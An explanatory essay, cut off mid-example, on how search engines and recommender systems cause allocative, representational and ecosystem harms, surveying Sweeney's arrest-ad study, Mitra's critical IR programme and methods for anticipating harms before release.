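# Anticipating or Mitigating the Social Harms of Search and Recommendation Systems

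## How search and recommendation systems cause harm, and when builders can respond

Search engines and recommender systems determine which few items, out of millions, a person sees first. A search engine responds to a typed query, while a recommender system selects items such as the next video, the posts in a feed or the products on a shop's front page without one, mostly based on what the person did before. Both draw on information retrieval (IR), a research field that began with library catalogues and document databases and now supplies methods for services that billions of people use.

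These systems can also attach suspicion to a person's name, steer opportunities away from a group of people, or deprive the websites they depend on of traffic. The people who study and build them disagree about when to address such harms. Some favour anticipation, which means identifying a likely harm before release and changing the design, the launch or the decision to build because of it. Others doubt that anyone can predict the harms that matter, and would rather release a system, watch what happens and correct it. Either approach has to deal with harm that can enter a ranking system at every step.

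### From the index to the click log

A search company first copies web pages into an index that records which words occur on which pages. A video platform starts from its uploads, and a shop from its catalogue. According to the editorial *Re-orienting search engine research in information science* (2024), search engines apply a very low quality threshold when they take in documents, so most of the sorting of good documents from bad happens during ranking.

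The system then scores each candidate item. Many search systems estimate the probability that a document is relevant to the query, an approach that Stephen Robertson and Karen Spärck Jones set out in 1976. Recommender systems more often estimate engagement, meaning the chance that a person will click, watch to the end, buy or share, and combine these estimates using weights that someone at the company chose. Neither score measures whether the item is true. Olteanu, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, in *FACTS-IR* (2019), warn that ranking for perceived satisfaction may come at the expense of factual information.

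The system then sorts the items by score, and users pay much less attention to items further down the list. *Sender vs Recipient Orientated Information Systems Revisited* (MacFarlane, Missaoui and colleagues, 2022) cites two early measurements. In a sample of 51,000 queries to the Excite search engine, 58% of users looked only at the first page of results. In 285 million sessions on AltaVista, about 85% of users looked at only one screen per query. Both studies date from the 1990s, so the exact figures are of historical interest, but they show why a place near the top is valuable. Researchers use the term "exposure" for the attention an item can expect from its position.

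Finally, the company records what people do (clicks, likes, ratings, rewritten queries) and retrains the scoring model on the record, which can make small differences grow. For example, two equally useful pages might score 0.51 and 0.50, and 60 of every 100 people might look at the top result and 30 at the second. If a third of those who look also click, the top page collects 20 clicks and the other page 10. A model that treats clicks as a sign of relevance will then rate the top page as twice as good, even though the original gap of 0.01 may have been noise. Olteanu and colleagues describe this as a rich-get-richer phenomenon. Engineers can correct for position if they know how much attention each place draws, but a click log doesn't show who looked at a result without clicking.

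An AI answer, the text that a language model writes in reply to a search, changes the later steps more than the earlier ones. The system still has to find material, and in the common design called retrieval-augmented generation, it retrieves passages and adds them to the model's input. The model then merges them into one piece of text, so the reader no longer sees the candidates side by side, and the text can contain an error that is in none of the sources. A reader satisfied with the answer also has little reason to click, so the source websites lose a visit and the company loses the click as a signal.

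Search systems that answer with a language model are also harder to audit. Trippas, Culpepper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Report from the 4th Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne* that traditional search gives repeatable lists of documents, while a language model's output varies from one request to the next. An auditor checking what a search engine shows for "CEO" can save the page and count the results, but with AI answers she has to ask the question many times and report how often each kind of answer came back.

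### Three kinds of harm

Writers commonly distinguish allocative harm, an unfair loss of opportunities or resources, from representational harm, in which a system's output demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. Another category, ecosystem harm, covers damage to the shared supply of information, such as fewer independent publishers or less reliable sources.

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) is the best-known early measurement, and it concerns adverts. It began when a search for the author's own name, Latanya Sweeney, brought up an advert suggesting she had been arrested. The advertiser, a seller of public records called Instant Checkmate, had no arrest record for her. Google places such adverts through an auction. The advertiser submits the search terms it wants, several versions of the text and a bid, which it pays only if somebody clicks. When someone searches, Google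 compares the bids and usually puts the highest first.

To test for a pattern, Sweeney collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names, according to earlier studies, were given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. In the autumn of 2012 she searched for each full name on google.com and on the news site reuters.com. On Reuters, 60% of Instant Checkmate's adverts for Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", against 48% for white-identifying names. On google.com, 92% of the company's adverts for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, against 80% for white-identifying names. Black-identifying names made up 38% of the sample but appeared with 366 of the company's 432 adverts on google.com. There were exceptions (81% of the adverts for Dustin, a white-identifying name, contained "arrest" on Reuters), but chance would very rarely produce gaps this large.

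It is less clear what caused this pattern. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, not first names. If so, the difference arose after the company submitted its instructions. Google's system may have learned it from clicks. If readers click more often on "arrested?" beside a Black-sounding name, a system that favours the more-clicked wording will reproduce their prejudice, even if no one intends it.

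In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Umoja Noble describes typing "black girls" into Google at the start of the 2010s and finding pornography at the top of the page, although nothing in the query was sexual. She argues that the cause was largely commercial, since industries with money and skill in search optimisation can dominate the results for words that name a group of people. Her evidence is a set of documented result pages, not a sample, so it can't show how common such results were. It does show that the dominant search engine of the day gave degrading results for a query that a child might type.

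In a third case, Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared the share of women in Google image results for various occupations with US labour statistics (*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, 2015). They downloaded the top 100 images for each occupation in July 2013 and paid online workers to label the gender of the people shown. They dropped ambiguous searches, such as "baker", which returned people with the surname Baker, and kept 45 occupations. For an occupation in which half the workers were women, their model predicted that women would appear in about 45% of the images (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). They also found weaker evidence that the results exaggerated whichever gender was already in the majority. Together, the two effects lowered women's share of the images in male-dominated jobs but roughly cancelled out in female-dominated ones.

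To test whether a gap of five points matters, Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs, waited two weeks, then showed them a manipulated set of images and asked again. The images accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. This effect is small and was measured immediately after a single viewing, so whether years of such images add up remains a conjecture. Participants also gave higher ratings to results that matched the stereotype of an occupation, so a system that learns from user feedback would learn the stereotype rather than correct it.

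*Search and Society* (Mitra, 2024) classifies all three cases as representational harm. Its examples of allocative harm are job adverts that offer women lower-paid work, and rankings that determine how many visitors reach a website funded by advertising. The two categories can overlap. The adverts Sweeney studied demean the person named, and they would also cause allocative harm if an employer or landlord saw them and chose another applicant. Sweeney measured what the adverts said but not what readers did next, so the study documents the representational harm, while the allocative harm is a plausible consequence.

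Ecosystem harm is the hardest to trace to a single result page, because individual searchers may notice nothing wrong. Publishers already shape their pages to rank well. If AI answers then satisfy readers without sending them to the publisher's site, the publisher can lose the income that paid for the reporting behind the answer. Publishers then produce less reporting, which eventually weakens the AI answers too, since they need fresh sources. An audit like Sweeney's or Kay's, which counts what appears on the page, would miss this harm.

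### When to act and how much to question

Arguments about these harms often conflate two separate questions: whether to act before or after a system's release, and how much of the system to question. A critic may object to a system's behaviour (what it shows to whom) or to its purpose and ownership (what it is for, who controls it and how it makes money). The arrest adverts illustrate the range of possible responses.

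| Response | When | What it questions | In the case of the arrest adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Before release | Behaviour | Run the advert texts against a few thousand names and compare groups before launch |
| Fair-ranking research | Before or after | Behaviour | Design a delivery rule that shows each wording equally often to every group |
| Post-release patch | After release | Behaviour | Remove the word "arrest" once somebody reports the pattern |
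| Refusal to build | Before release | Purpose | Never sell private people's names as search terms for adverts |
| Withdrawal or new ownership | After release | Purpose and ownership | Close the business down, or put it under other control |

"Mitigation" can mean repairing a system after release, or repairing it at any time while taking its purpose and basic design as given. Fair-ranking research is mitigation in the second sense, but a team can build its methods into a product before anybody uses it. Shutting down a service that has run for ten years happens after release, but it doesn't take the service's purpose or design as given. Mitra proposes that researchers should choose what to build from a stated view of a good society. This would have them both act earlier and question a system's purpose, and a reader can accept one of these changes and reject the other.

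Focusing on behaviour still requires a judgement about values. Kay and colleagues describe three targets for the gender balance of image results: leave the exaggeration in place, match the real share of women in each job, or show men and women equally. A designer can use labour statistics to check whether she has met the second target, but not to decide whether to aim for it. Kay and colleagues decline to choose among the three. Co-author Sean Munson said in University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) that he would feel better if designers were at least "making conscious choices".

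Both camps appeal to the Collingridge dilemma when they argue about timing. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many users, businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This dependence is called entrenchment.

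The Collingridge dilemma partly supports both acting early and correcting later. Those who want to act early argue that if a technology only gets harder to change as it becomes entrenched, the time to press for change is before launch, even with imperfect knowledge. Those who want to correct later argue that designers who can't know the effects will guard against the wrong ones and may block something useful. Collingridge himself used the dilemma to argue for technologies that stay easy to change.

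The dilemma applies to some parts of ranking systems more than others. An engineer can alter a weight in a scoring formula years after launch, often quickly, so the owner can still change the system's behaviour fairly easily. The arrangements that form around the formula are harder to change, because websites organise their work around a ranking, advertisers build budgets on it, and users get used to one supplier. *Re-orienting search engine research in information science* reports that Microsoft's Bing, the most frequently mentioned rival to Google, had about 6% of the US search market and 3% of the European one in 2023. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for a system's purpose and ownership than for its behaviour, at least where somebody notices the bad behaviour and the owner wants to fix it.

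### The argument inside information retrieval

Worries of this kind are older than the web. Belkin and Robertson (1976) raised them in *Some ethical and political implications of theoretical research in information science*, at the annual meeting of the American Society for Information Science. Robertson was also helping to build the foundations of the field, and his model of relevance appeared that same year.

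According to MacFarlane and colleagues, Belkin and Robertson distinguished systems that the recipient of information controls from systems that the sender controls. To serve searchers well, researchers have to study what searchers know before and after a request. But a sender can use the same findings to tailor messages to its own ends, and Belkin and Robertson named political propaganda and advertising as dangers. They compared their position to that of nuclear physicists and geneticists, and asked whether researchers should do theoretical work that serves sender-controlled systems at all. They hoped the two kinds of system would prove different enough to prevent abuse, but they weren't confident, writing that "if the possibility for malign application exists, it will be realized".

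That objection was raised before any product existed, and it concerns the basic question of who controls the system and for what purpose. In *Moral Issues in Information Science*, Capurro (1985) still discussed it under the heading of research that should not be attempted, and agreed with two earlier writers that colleagues should not underestimate it. The research went ahead anyway, and advertising came to pay for most of web search.

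The subject later returned to the centre of the field in a narrower form. In 2018 about 60 researchers met in Lorne, Australia, for the third in a series of strategic workshops on the future of IR, and listed fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency among the important directions for research. A workshop at the field's main conference in 2019 added safety, meaning resistance to manipulation and protection of users from harmful content. Olteanu and colleagues drew up a mostly technical agenda there. Its questions include which measures of fairness to optimise, whether to intervene in the data, the model or the finished ranking, and how to rely less on clicks collected by systems that were already unfair.

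The participants knew that the measures hid disagreements. They observed that in online shopping, customers want the best product at the lowest price, the shop wants the highest margin, and producers want to beat their competitors, so a ranking that is fair to one party may be unfair to another. Still, the agenda took the shop and its ranking as given and aimed to improve how they behaved.

Participants in the fourth strategic workshop, in February 2025, reconsidered the purpose of IR research. They concluded that earlier reports had paid little attention to effects on society such as fake news and election interference. Trippas and colleagues report that one of the seven focus groups, on "societal, democratic, and emancipatory values", urged IR researchers to state the values that govern their work, debate them openly, and develop methods for building them into systems. The group singled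 out monetisation and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as aims whose social effects need scrutiny.

This may not represent the field as a whole. When the organisers asked invited researchers beforehand which topics mattered, they mentioned generative retrieval 19 times and ethics, fairness and social responsibility 9 times. The focus group said that many colleagues regard their work as neutral and may not see how values are relevant to it. It added that researchers who commit to explicit values may build less effective systems, have papers rejected by prestigious venues, and lose access to the datasets and internships that companies provide.

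## Deciding in advance what search systems should be for

The focus group at the 2025 workshop asked IR researchers to state and debate their values. In *Search and Society*, Mitra goes further, asking that those values decide what researchers work on. This is agenda-setting, the strongest form of anticipation. Someone who sets an agenda works out what kind of search a good society would need, instead of looking for faults in a system that already exists or soon will.

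### Why Mitra thinks repair is too narrow

Mitra circulated the paper as a preprint in 2024, while he worked at Microsoft, and published it in *Information Retrieval Research* in March 2025. He starts from the claim that search engines and recommender systems aren't neutral look-up tools. A search engine infers what somebody wants from a few words and estimates which pages would satisfy them, and other designers could have built it to do this differently. Because one system serves so many people, its designers influence which businesses find customers and which political ideas people come across.

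Mitra's next premise is that designers always work towards some picture of the future, whether or not they describe it. A team that ranks videos by expected watch time, for example, is working towards a world in which people watch more video, even if its members see their job as prediction. He holds that researchers who leave politics out of their work still have a political effect, because they help keep existing arrangements in place.

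On this view, mitigation research takes too much for granted. Researchers usually ask how to make a ranking fairer or reduce misinformation in the results, while assuming that a few companies will keep running the system centrally and for profit. Mitra observes that when language models began answering searches, IR researchers concentrated on fair representation and false statements. They paid much less attention to how AI answers would affect the wider supply of information, or how much control the systems' owners would gain. Researchers who ask only how to make a system fair may also never consider whether it should be dismantled.

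The argument's weakest premise is its empirical one. Mitra finds little published evidence that research on fair ranking has changed any popular search engine. He acknowledges that companies may have adopted the methods without saying so, since they have commercial reasons to keep their ranking secret and don't want to help people manipulate it. The lack of evidence is a good reason to ask for disclosure, but it doesn't show that mitigation has failed.

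Mitra concludes that researchers should describe the futures they want and explain how their work would help bring them about. He borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for these visions from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the relations between science and society. They define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to help them reach. Many people have to share the vision, organisations have to back it with money and rules, and somebody has to keep presenting it in public. Google's stated mission, to organise the world's information and make it accessible to everyone, comes close to meeting these conditions. Several imaginaries can compete at once, and one can guide a whole field without anyone arguing for it.

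For the explanation, Mitra uses a theory of change, an account of the steps and assumptions by which a piece of work should bring about a social result. The *Call for IR for Good Papers*, for a track he co-chaired at the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval, gives the example of researchers who make a ranking model more efficient and claim that this helps the environment. They are assuming that the number of searches will not grow enough to cancel out the energy saved on each one, and writing this assumption down lets someone check it. If a model needs half the energy per search, but people and companies run it three times as often, it will use 50% more energy than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

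Mitra also sees a chance to choose a direction before the companies that dominate search choose one for everybody, because language models have unsettled both search products and the research field. This is the Collingridge case for acting early. The chance may have been briefer than he hoped. By his own account, chat-based search went from an aspiration to a web-wide service in two years, and *A Research Vision for Web Search on Emerging Topics* (Rieger, Dietze and Yu, 2025) already describes generated summaries as a growing part of the dominant search engines.

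### Society first, owners last

To choose between futures, researchers need some idea of whose needs matter most. Mitra ranks these needs in a pyramid, with society's interest in knowledge, public education and social movements at the base as the most fundamental. The needs of consumers, who search, and of producers, who write, film and sell, come next. Owners' needs, such as revenue and market share, come last. Owners' needs should never override those of consumers and producers, and nobody's needs should override society's.

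This order puts society before the user, so a designer has to ask whether an AI answer takes away the visits that pay for reporting. If it does, saving the user two minutes can't justify it, though by the usual standard that saving would make the answer an improvement. It is unclear how strictly to apply the order, because taken literally it would let a tiny benefit to society outweigh a large harm to users. It also leaves open who speaks for society when its members disagree. Mitra calls for frameworks to weigh these needs but doesn't supply one.

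He objects to assuming that a narrowly defined gain in fairness must do some good in the world when nobody has traced how it would. He says explicitly that he isn't asking for less research on fairness.

Rieger and colleagues have tried to work the way he recommends. They start from the imaginary of a "healthy and emancipatory information ecosystem" and derive goals for searches about topics still developing, such as US tariffs in the spring of 2025. Sources on such topics are few and change quickly, and search engines don't yet have the clicks and links they normally use to judge quality. Rieger and colleagues want people to learn from these searches, notice that the facts may change, and form their opinions responsibly. They propose to study how present search engines handle new topics, work out what a better system would need, and then build it.

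Much of this could appear in an ordinary research proposal, but the imaginary does affect how they would judge a summary. They want to test what readers learn from it and whether it gives readers a false sense of certainty. The imaginary also leads them to consider alternatives to existing search engines as well as improvements to them.

### From many visions to one aim

In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, Mitra (2025) defines emancipatory IR as research on search and recommendation that sets out to challenge all forms of oppression, as part of wider political action. He takes a sequence of tasks from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: diagnose what is wrong, imagine workable alternatives, and explain how to get there.

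Mitra proposes concrete projects, such as learning to rank search results well without recording what users do. Companies would then have less reason to keep such records, and governments would have less to seize. He would also have researchers turn down government and security funding for work like better search across languages, which helps ordinary readers but can help an intelligence agency watch people abroad.

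Mitra's third paper, *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), is the most combative. It divides research on search and society into a liberal frame and a critical frame, each with its own goals, methods and values. Mitra had left the technology industry the year before, after nearly two decades, because he objected to its effect on society.

In Mitra's account, researchers in the liberal frame want systems to have properties such as fairness, confidentiality and transparency, and try to achieve these with algorithms. They tend to favour individual rights, free speech and market economies, though they often present their work as apolitical. Researchers in the critical frame start with the outcomes they want for society, such as social justice and democracy. They ask who controls a system as well as how it behaves, and they may repair it, refuse to build it or build a rival. He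 concedes that real research doesn't divide this neatly, and that much work on fairness has roots in critical scholarship.

The shared aim of the critical frame is nondomination, a society where no group dominates or exploits another. Mitra takes this aim from critical theory, a tradition that began with the Frankfurt School of philosophers in the early twentieth century and studies power to challenge it. For him, nondomination supplies the concept of the public interest that Belkin and Robertson found missing in 1976. A fair or transparent system is, in his view, good only to the extent that it helps people challenge oppression and govern themselves.

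His best argument for such an aim concerns equal expected exposure, a common definition of fair ranking. Under this rule, items equally relevant to a query should receive the same attention on average. Mitra imagines two articles about the US civil rights movement, both relevant to the topic, one from an anti-racist position and the other from a white supremacist one. The rule gives them equal exposure. Anyone who finds this wrong must object on grounds other than relevance to the topic.

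A defender of the rule could answer that white supremacist articles tend to be inaccurate, and that a good measure of relevance would already account for accuracy and the source's reputation. This would settle many cases, but two accurate articles can still differ in what they present as an injustice.

Whoever decides which articles are harmful gains considerable power. On this question, an earlier draft of Mitra's *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* said only that the decision requires a view of what is good for society. The later version adds that a platform must not decide alone, because its owner would then control what counts as acceptable speech. Mitra wants search systems to include places where communities can deliberate about such questions.

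Mitra also lists ways for researchers to act on this aim, such as agreeing on red lines, or kinds of work that nobody in the field should do. His examples are generated adverts and other technologies whose core objective is to manipulate public opinion at scale. A search company knows a great deal about each user's behaviour, and a language model can write a different text for each user. He warns that a person might receive every piece of information in whatever form is most likely to change what she buys or how she votes. The line would be hard to draw, since every advertiser tries to persuade, and researchers who want to detect manipulative adverts may have to generate some.

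Another approach is to build non-profit, public-service search platforms. The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra presented one attempt, OpenWebSearch.eu, at ECIR, where he asked the audience to imagine a search engine assembled from parts that many institutions supply under public standards (Anand, Urbano and colleagues, 2026, *Report on the 48th European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR 2026)*). Mitra has reservations about European work on open search because its supporters argue from "digital sovereignty", which he thinks leads to a different kind of openness from the one that poorer countries and marginalised groups need. In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* he also warns that decentralisation is not enough, because a decentralised platform can be as hostile to marginalised people as a central one if nobody governs it well.

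### An image search for "CEO"

All three papers use image results for occupations as an example, and the most recent one uses "CEO". Suppose women hold 30% of chief executive posts but appear in only 10% of the first 100 images for "CEO" (both figures are invented).

The company can leave the results alone, arguing that they reflect what websites publish and people click on, not its own opinion. Some users may prefer these results, as the ratings in the study by Kay and colleagues suggest. But the ranking already reflects design choices, and if the company retrains it on users' clicks, the shortage of women may persist or grow.

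It can also rebalance the ranking. It would have to replace 20 of the 100 images with pictures of women to match the labour statistics, or 40 to show equal numbers of women and men. An engineer can do this within the existing system, and everyone who searches will see the result. The same study gives some reason to think this would matter, though the effect was small. But somebody has to choose the target, and somebody has to label the gender of the people pictured, often from appearance alone. Viewers would learn nothing about why so few women run companies, and if the page showed equal numbers, some might conclude there was no longer a problem.

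Mitra would use part of the page to teach how women's work and the work of people of colour came to be overlooked and undervalued. In *Search and Society* he suggests that feminist, queer and anti-racist scholars, activists and artists should create the material. The material would address the cause of the imbalance, which the other two responses do not. But someone who wants a picture for a slide may scroll past it. Somebody also has to decide who writes it and what it should contain in each country, and Mitra offers no test of whether it would change anyone's mind.

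He writes that the choice depends on whether the goal is to defend the system against accusations of bias or to give material support to social justice. That contrast is too stark, because a company could rebalance the images and also put the history beside them, and rebalancing may do some good by itself. The example is more persuasive in showing how the way a problem is framed limits people's ideas, because an engineer whose task is fair ranking will probably never think of using the page to teach.

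### What researchers have tried so far

The request that authors write down their theory of change is the mildest part of the programme and the part that has come furthest in practice. Mitra tried it as co-chair, with Maria Heuss, of ECIR's IR-for-Good track. The *Call for “IR for Good” Papers* for 2025 introduced the track through concerns such as algorithmic bias, fairness, privacy and transparency. The topics for 2026 were areas where research might benefit society, including public health, racial justice and workers' rights. In *What is IR-for-Good?*, Heuss and Mitra explain that they wanted to encourage a wider range of methods and to hold themselves accountable for doing some good.

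ECIR required a section on social benefit in every paper that proposed a new tool, method, dataset or intervention. It recommended that authors explain which need the work meets, which conditions must hold for it to do so, how likely those conditions are, and what new harms might follow. Position papers and critiques were exempt, since their authors have to argue these points anyway.

One example in the call is a claim that a ranking method contributes to gender justice. ECIR suggests asking whether the method assumes there are only two genders, and whether it gives companies a reason to collect more private data about marginalised people. It also asks for a use, such as job recommendation, where researchers can reliably demonstrate a benefit. Reviewers can usefully ask these questions whether or not they share Mitra's politics.

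The track received 56 papers and accepted 19. The call used the word "require" for the section. Anand and colleagues also refer to it as a requirement, but they write that the organisers "encouraged" authors to include it. They don't report how many authors wrote one, or whether reviewers rejected any paper because its section was poorly reasoned. Mitra also co-wrote their report, so it isn't an outside assessment.

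The track gave its best paper prize to a study of political stance and consistency in large language models, and its honourable mention to one on bias in book recommendations at Danish public libraries. Both subjects would have suited the older call, but this is weak evidence against the new call. The chairs planned their changes in the summer of 2025 and papers were due on 28 October, so authors had little time to design research around them.

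A more openly political effort followed at SIGIR, the field's main conference, which met in Melbourne in July 2026. *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)* (Mitra, Mckay and colleagues, 2026) proposed a day of short talks and group discussions in which participants would identify risks, imagine better ways to find information, and draft a manifesto for the rest of the field. ASIS&T's *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)* announced a half-day workshop on 6 November 2026 that also aimed to produce a co-written manifesto. ASIS&T is the successor to the society where Belkin and Robertson presented their warning fifty years earlier.

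### Disagreement, neutrality and control

Mitra himself raises the objection that researchers disagree about politics. They differ widely in their cultures, values and understanding of history, and he suspects that asking them to define a good society would cause discord. The word "fairness" lets them cooperate without agreeing on a definition. After several years of work on fair ranking, he has concluded that avoiding the question is self-defeating, since researchers can't tell whether they have done any good if they never say what good they intend. This is a strong argument for researchers to state their values, but it doesn't show that they have to hold the same ones. A libertarian and a socialist could each write a theory of change and check the other's assumptions.

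Mitra seems to have become less accepting of disagreement within the field. Belkin and Robertson wanted the field to base itself on a social ideology. In 2024, Mitra disagreed with them on this point, arguing that the field should make room for diverse visions rather than look for a universal one. Two years later, Mitra sided with the critical theorist Christian Fuchs in holding that the critical frame should not remain one alternative among many, and that the ultimate goal is "a unified critical approach to information studies".

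The two statements are compatible up to a point. Mitra never held that all visions of the future are equally valid, and people who share the aim of nondomination can still picture very different societies. But he now lists anti-capitalism among the commitments of the critical frame. A researcher who believes that competition between companies is the best protection against a dominant search engine could have joined the debate he proposed in 2024, but would not fit easily into the approach he proposed in 2026. Mitra and colleagues drew a narrower boundary for their SIGIR workshop. They welcomed everyone who supports just, emancipatory and democratic futures, and warned that they would ask anyone who tried to debate whether some group of people deserves justice to leave.

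One can also fairly ask what entitles computer scientists to choose a future for everyone else. Mitra agrees that they shouldn't do it alone, and wants them to work with social scientists, lawyers, civil rights advocates and artists. Anand and colleagues report that panellists at ECIR likewise cautioned against casting technologists as liberators. Wider consultation would bring in knowledge that engineers lack, but it would not give the group a public mandate. The scholars and activists who join may also be closer to Mitra's politics than most search engine users are.

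Some researchers want search engines to be even-handed between political viewpoints. Mitra cites Morik and colleagues, who use fair exposure for different ends of the political spectrum as a motivating case, and a related study by Kulshrestha and colleagues. He objects that a left-right spectrum oversimplifies politics, that the range of acceptable opinion keeps shifting, and that equal exposure treats opposing views as equally good when they may not be. He adds that this research makes it seem normal for platform owners to steer public debate.

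That last reply also counts against his own position. If owners shouldn't steer debate, they shouldn't decide who is oppressed and then promote that side. Mitra recognizes this problem, and while he rejects neutrality between oppressor and oppressed, he insists that platform owners must not gain the power to define which is which. He suggests that communities of experts could add context to results, or that people searching for the same thing could talk to each other on the page, but he offers both as questions for research. Until someone shows that such arrangements work, anyone who distrusts the owners as much as Mitra does has a good reason to prefer even-handed ranking, even if they share his politics.

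The objection with the largest practical consequences is that researchers don't control what companies deploy. Mitra accepts that researchers can't make a platform's owner use their methods, and Rieger and colleagues expect to struggle because academics have limited access to real platforms, logs and computing power. Academic research on fair ranking depends just as much on the owner's consent, so the objection gives academics no reason to work on that instead. Engineers inside a company, by contrast, can often change a ranking quickly but can rarely change how the company makes its money.

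Mitra proposes that researchers act outside the owner's control by building alternatives, refusing harmful work and organising colleagues. He also asks the field to find independent funding and to protect people who face reprisals. But alternatives need users, and even Microsoft's Bing has drawn few users away from Google. Refusal works only if other capable researchers also refuse, and Belkin and Robertson's warning did not stop the field.

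## Looking for foreseeable harms before release

Engineers at a search company can rarely change how it makes money, but they can examine a new feature for likely harms before anybody uses it. Supporters of this more modest form of anticipation expect companies to keep building search engines and recommender systems, but ask them to look for harms first and revise the design based on what they find. Supporters can disagree with Mitra, and with each other, about what a good society would be, as long as they agree that some outcomes are worth avoiding.

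Allan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI*, report that a workshop of 44 experts recommended considering effects on society before, during and after development. Thinking of the right effects is difficult. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, complain that researchers mostly discuss a small range of harms suited to algorithmic fixes and overlook many others that are just as likely.

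Anticipating harms helps only if a team finds harms it would otherwise have missed and then changes something as a result. Most of the methods, and most of the evidence about them, concern finding harms.

### Lists of harms and their causes

A harm taxonomy is a categorized list of harms that earlier systems have caused or that researchers have predicted. For each harm, a team asks whether its planned system could cause it and who would be affected. This gives the team a list of possible harms to test for or design against.

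Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, compiled their taxonomy from 172 papers, reports and frameworks. They recorded how each source described harm and merged overlapping descriptions until five themes remained: allocative, representational, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social system harm. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups. Interpersonal harm occurs when a system damages relations between people, for example by making harassment easier. Social system harm covers effects such as growing inequality and would include ecosystem harm.

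The themes divide into narrower types, which are easier to turn into tests. The example for "erasing social groups" is a woman who searched for "lesbian wedding" and kept seeing straight weddings. A team building an image search could run a few hundred similar queries and check who is missing from the results. One example for "demeaning social groups" is Sweeney's study of arrest adverts. The companies behind those adverts had no such list in 2012, but a company planning something similar today would find the danger described there.

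A taxonomy doesn't show how likely or serious a harm would be in a team's own system. It also has the same gaps as its sources. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources mostly reflect Eurocentric views and leave out the work of community campaigners. Their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which probably helped make both major themes.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) lists harms along with 16 mechanisms, collected from existing research, by which generative AI may damage information access. It uses a framework by Gausen and colleagues that connects such mechanisms to the large-scale consequences they produce and the resulting risks to particular people. The mechanisms matter most to a designer because they are where she can intervene.

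| Consequence | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Disruption of the information ecosystem | Content pollution; the "game of telephone" effect; search engine manipulation; degrading retrieval quality; direct model access; the paradox of reuse |
| Concentration of power | A compute and data moat (few firms have enough of either); AI persuasion; AI alignment (training models to follow chosen values) |
| Marginalisation | Appropriation of data labour; bias amplification; AI exploitation and doxing (exposing private details) |
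| Innovation decay | Industry capture of research; pollution of research artefacts |
| Ecological impact | Resource demand and waste; persuasive advertising |

Some of these mechanisms involve a fault or an attack. In the "game of telephone", a model restates what it has retrieved and introduces small errors or drops the context. A newer form of search engine manipulation exploits the language models that some search companies use to label which pages are relevant to a query. A website owner could run a similar model privately and rewrite a page until it scores well. A search team could try this attack on its own system before launch.

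Other mechanisms can cause harm even when the system works as intended. One is the loss of visits to the websites that a search engine draws on, which Taraborelli called the "paradox of reuse". An AI assistant that searches on a user's behalf also writes its own queries, and may phrase them differently from a person. The search engine then has to serve both assistants and people, and nobody yet understands the consequences well.

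Mitra and colleagues describe their account as incomplete and speculative. It gives no probabilities, and its entries differ greatly in scale. A product team can defend a system against manipulated pages, but it can't do much about a few companies owning most of the computing power. A team that plans its work from the list will probably address problems like manipulated pages and leave concentrated ownership to others.

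### Mapping effects on the people who use a product

A team can start from the product instead of a list and work outwards. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) adapts two workshop methods for this. In one, the Futures Wheel, participants write the product in the middle of a board, imagine that everybody uses it, and ask what happens next. They place the consequences they all find plausible in a ring around it, then repeat the question for a second and a third ring. For AI answers, the rings might read "people open fewer news sites", "local papers lose advertising income" and "nobody reports on the council".

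To make an Empathy Map, participants choose one person the product affects and write down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues asked each team to pick one person they could easily relate to and one they couldn't. With either method, participants then mark effects as good or bad, group them, and propose remedies for the risks.

Teams using these methods did clearly better than teams with a blank board. But the outer rings of a Futures Wheel are guesses that depend on earlier guesses. If each step has a 70% chance of following from the last, a consequence in the third ring has only about a 34% chance of happening. The rule that everyone must find an effect plausible can also exclude a correct idea that only one person can recognise.

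### One query and three ways to answer it

Scenario writing follows a particular person through a particular use of a system. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) applied it to AI answers before chatbots had become a common way to search. The paper responded to three Google proposals from 2021: a research paper that imagined search engines answering like subject experts, and two language models, LaMDA and MUM.

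Shah and Bender began with a classification of search strategies by Nicholas Belkin, co-author of the 1976 warning, and his colleagues, to avoid choosing only convenient examples. The strategies differ in four ways: whether the person searches for a known thing or scans what is there, whether she wants to select something or to learn, whether she can specify what she wants or will recognise it when she sees it, and whether she wants the item itself or information about it. These four either-or distinctions give 16 strategies. Shah and Bender matched these against a list of 20 intentions that people have when they search, which fell under five of the strategies, and considered how a conversational system would handle examples of each.

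In one example, somebody in the United States wants to phone a nurse for advice at night. She types "What is the number of a 24-hour advice nurse?" She doesn't know that the right number depends on her hospital or her insurance plan.

A librarian might well know this from earlier requests. He would correct her question before answering it, by asking which insurer or healthcare provider she uses, and then help her find that organisation's number.

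A conventional search engine doesn't prompt the caller for her insurer's name. It does return links that show which organisation runs each nurse line. She may overlook this, but if she sees three insurers on one page, she has a chance of realising that she needs her own insurer's line.

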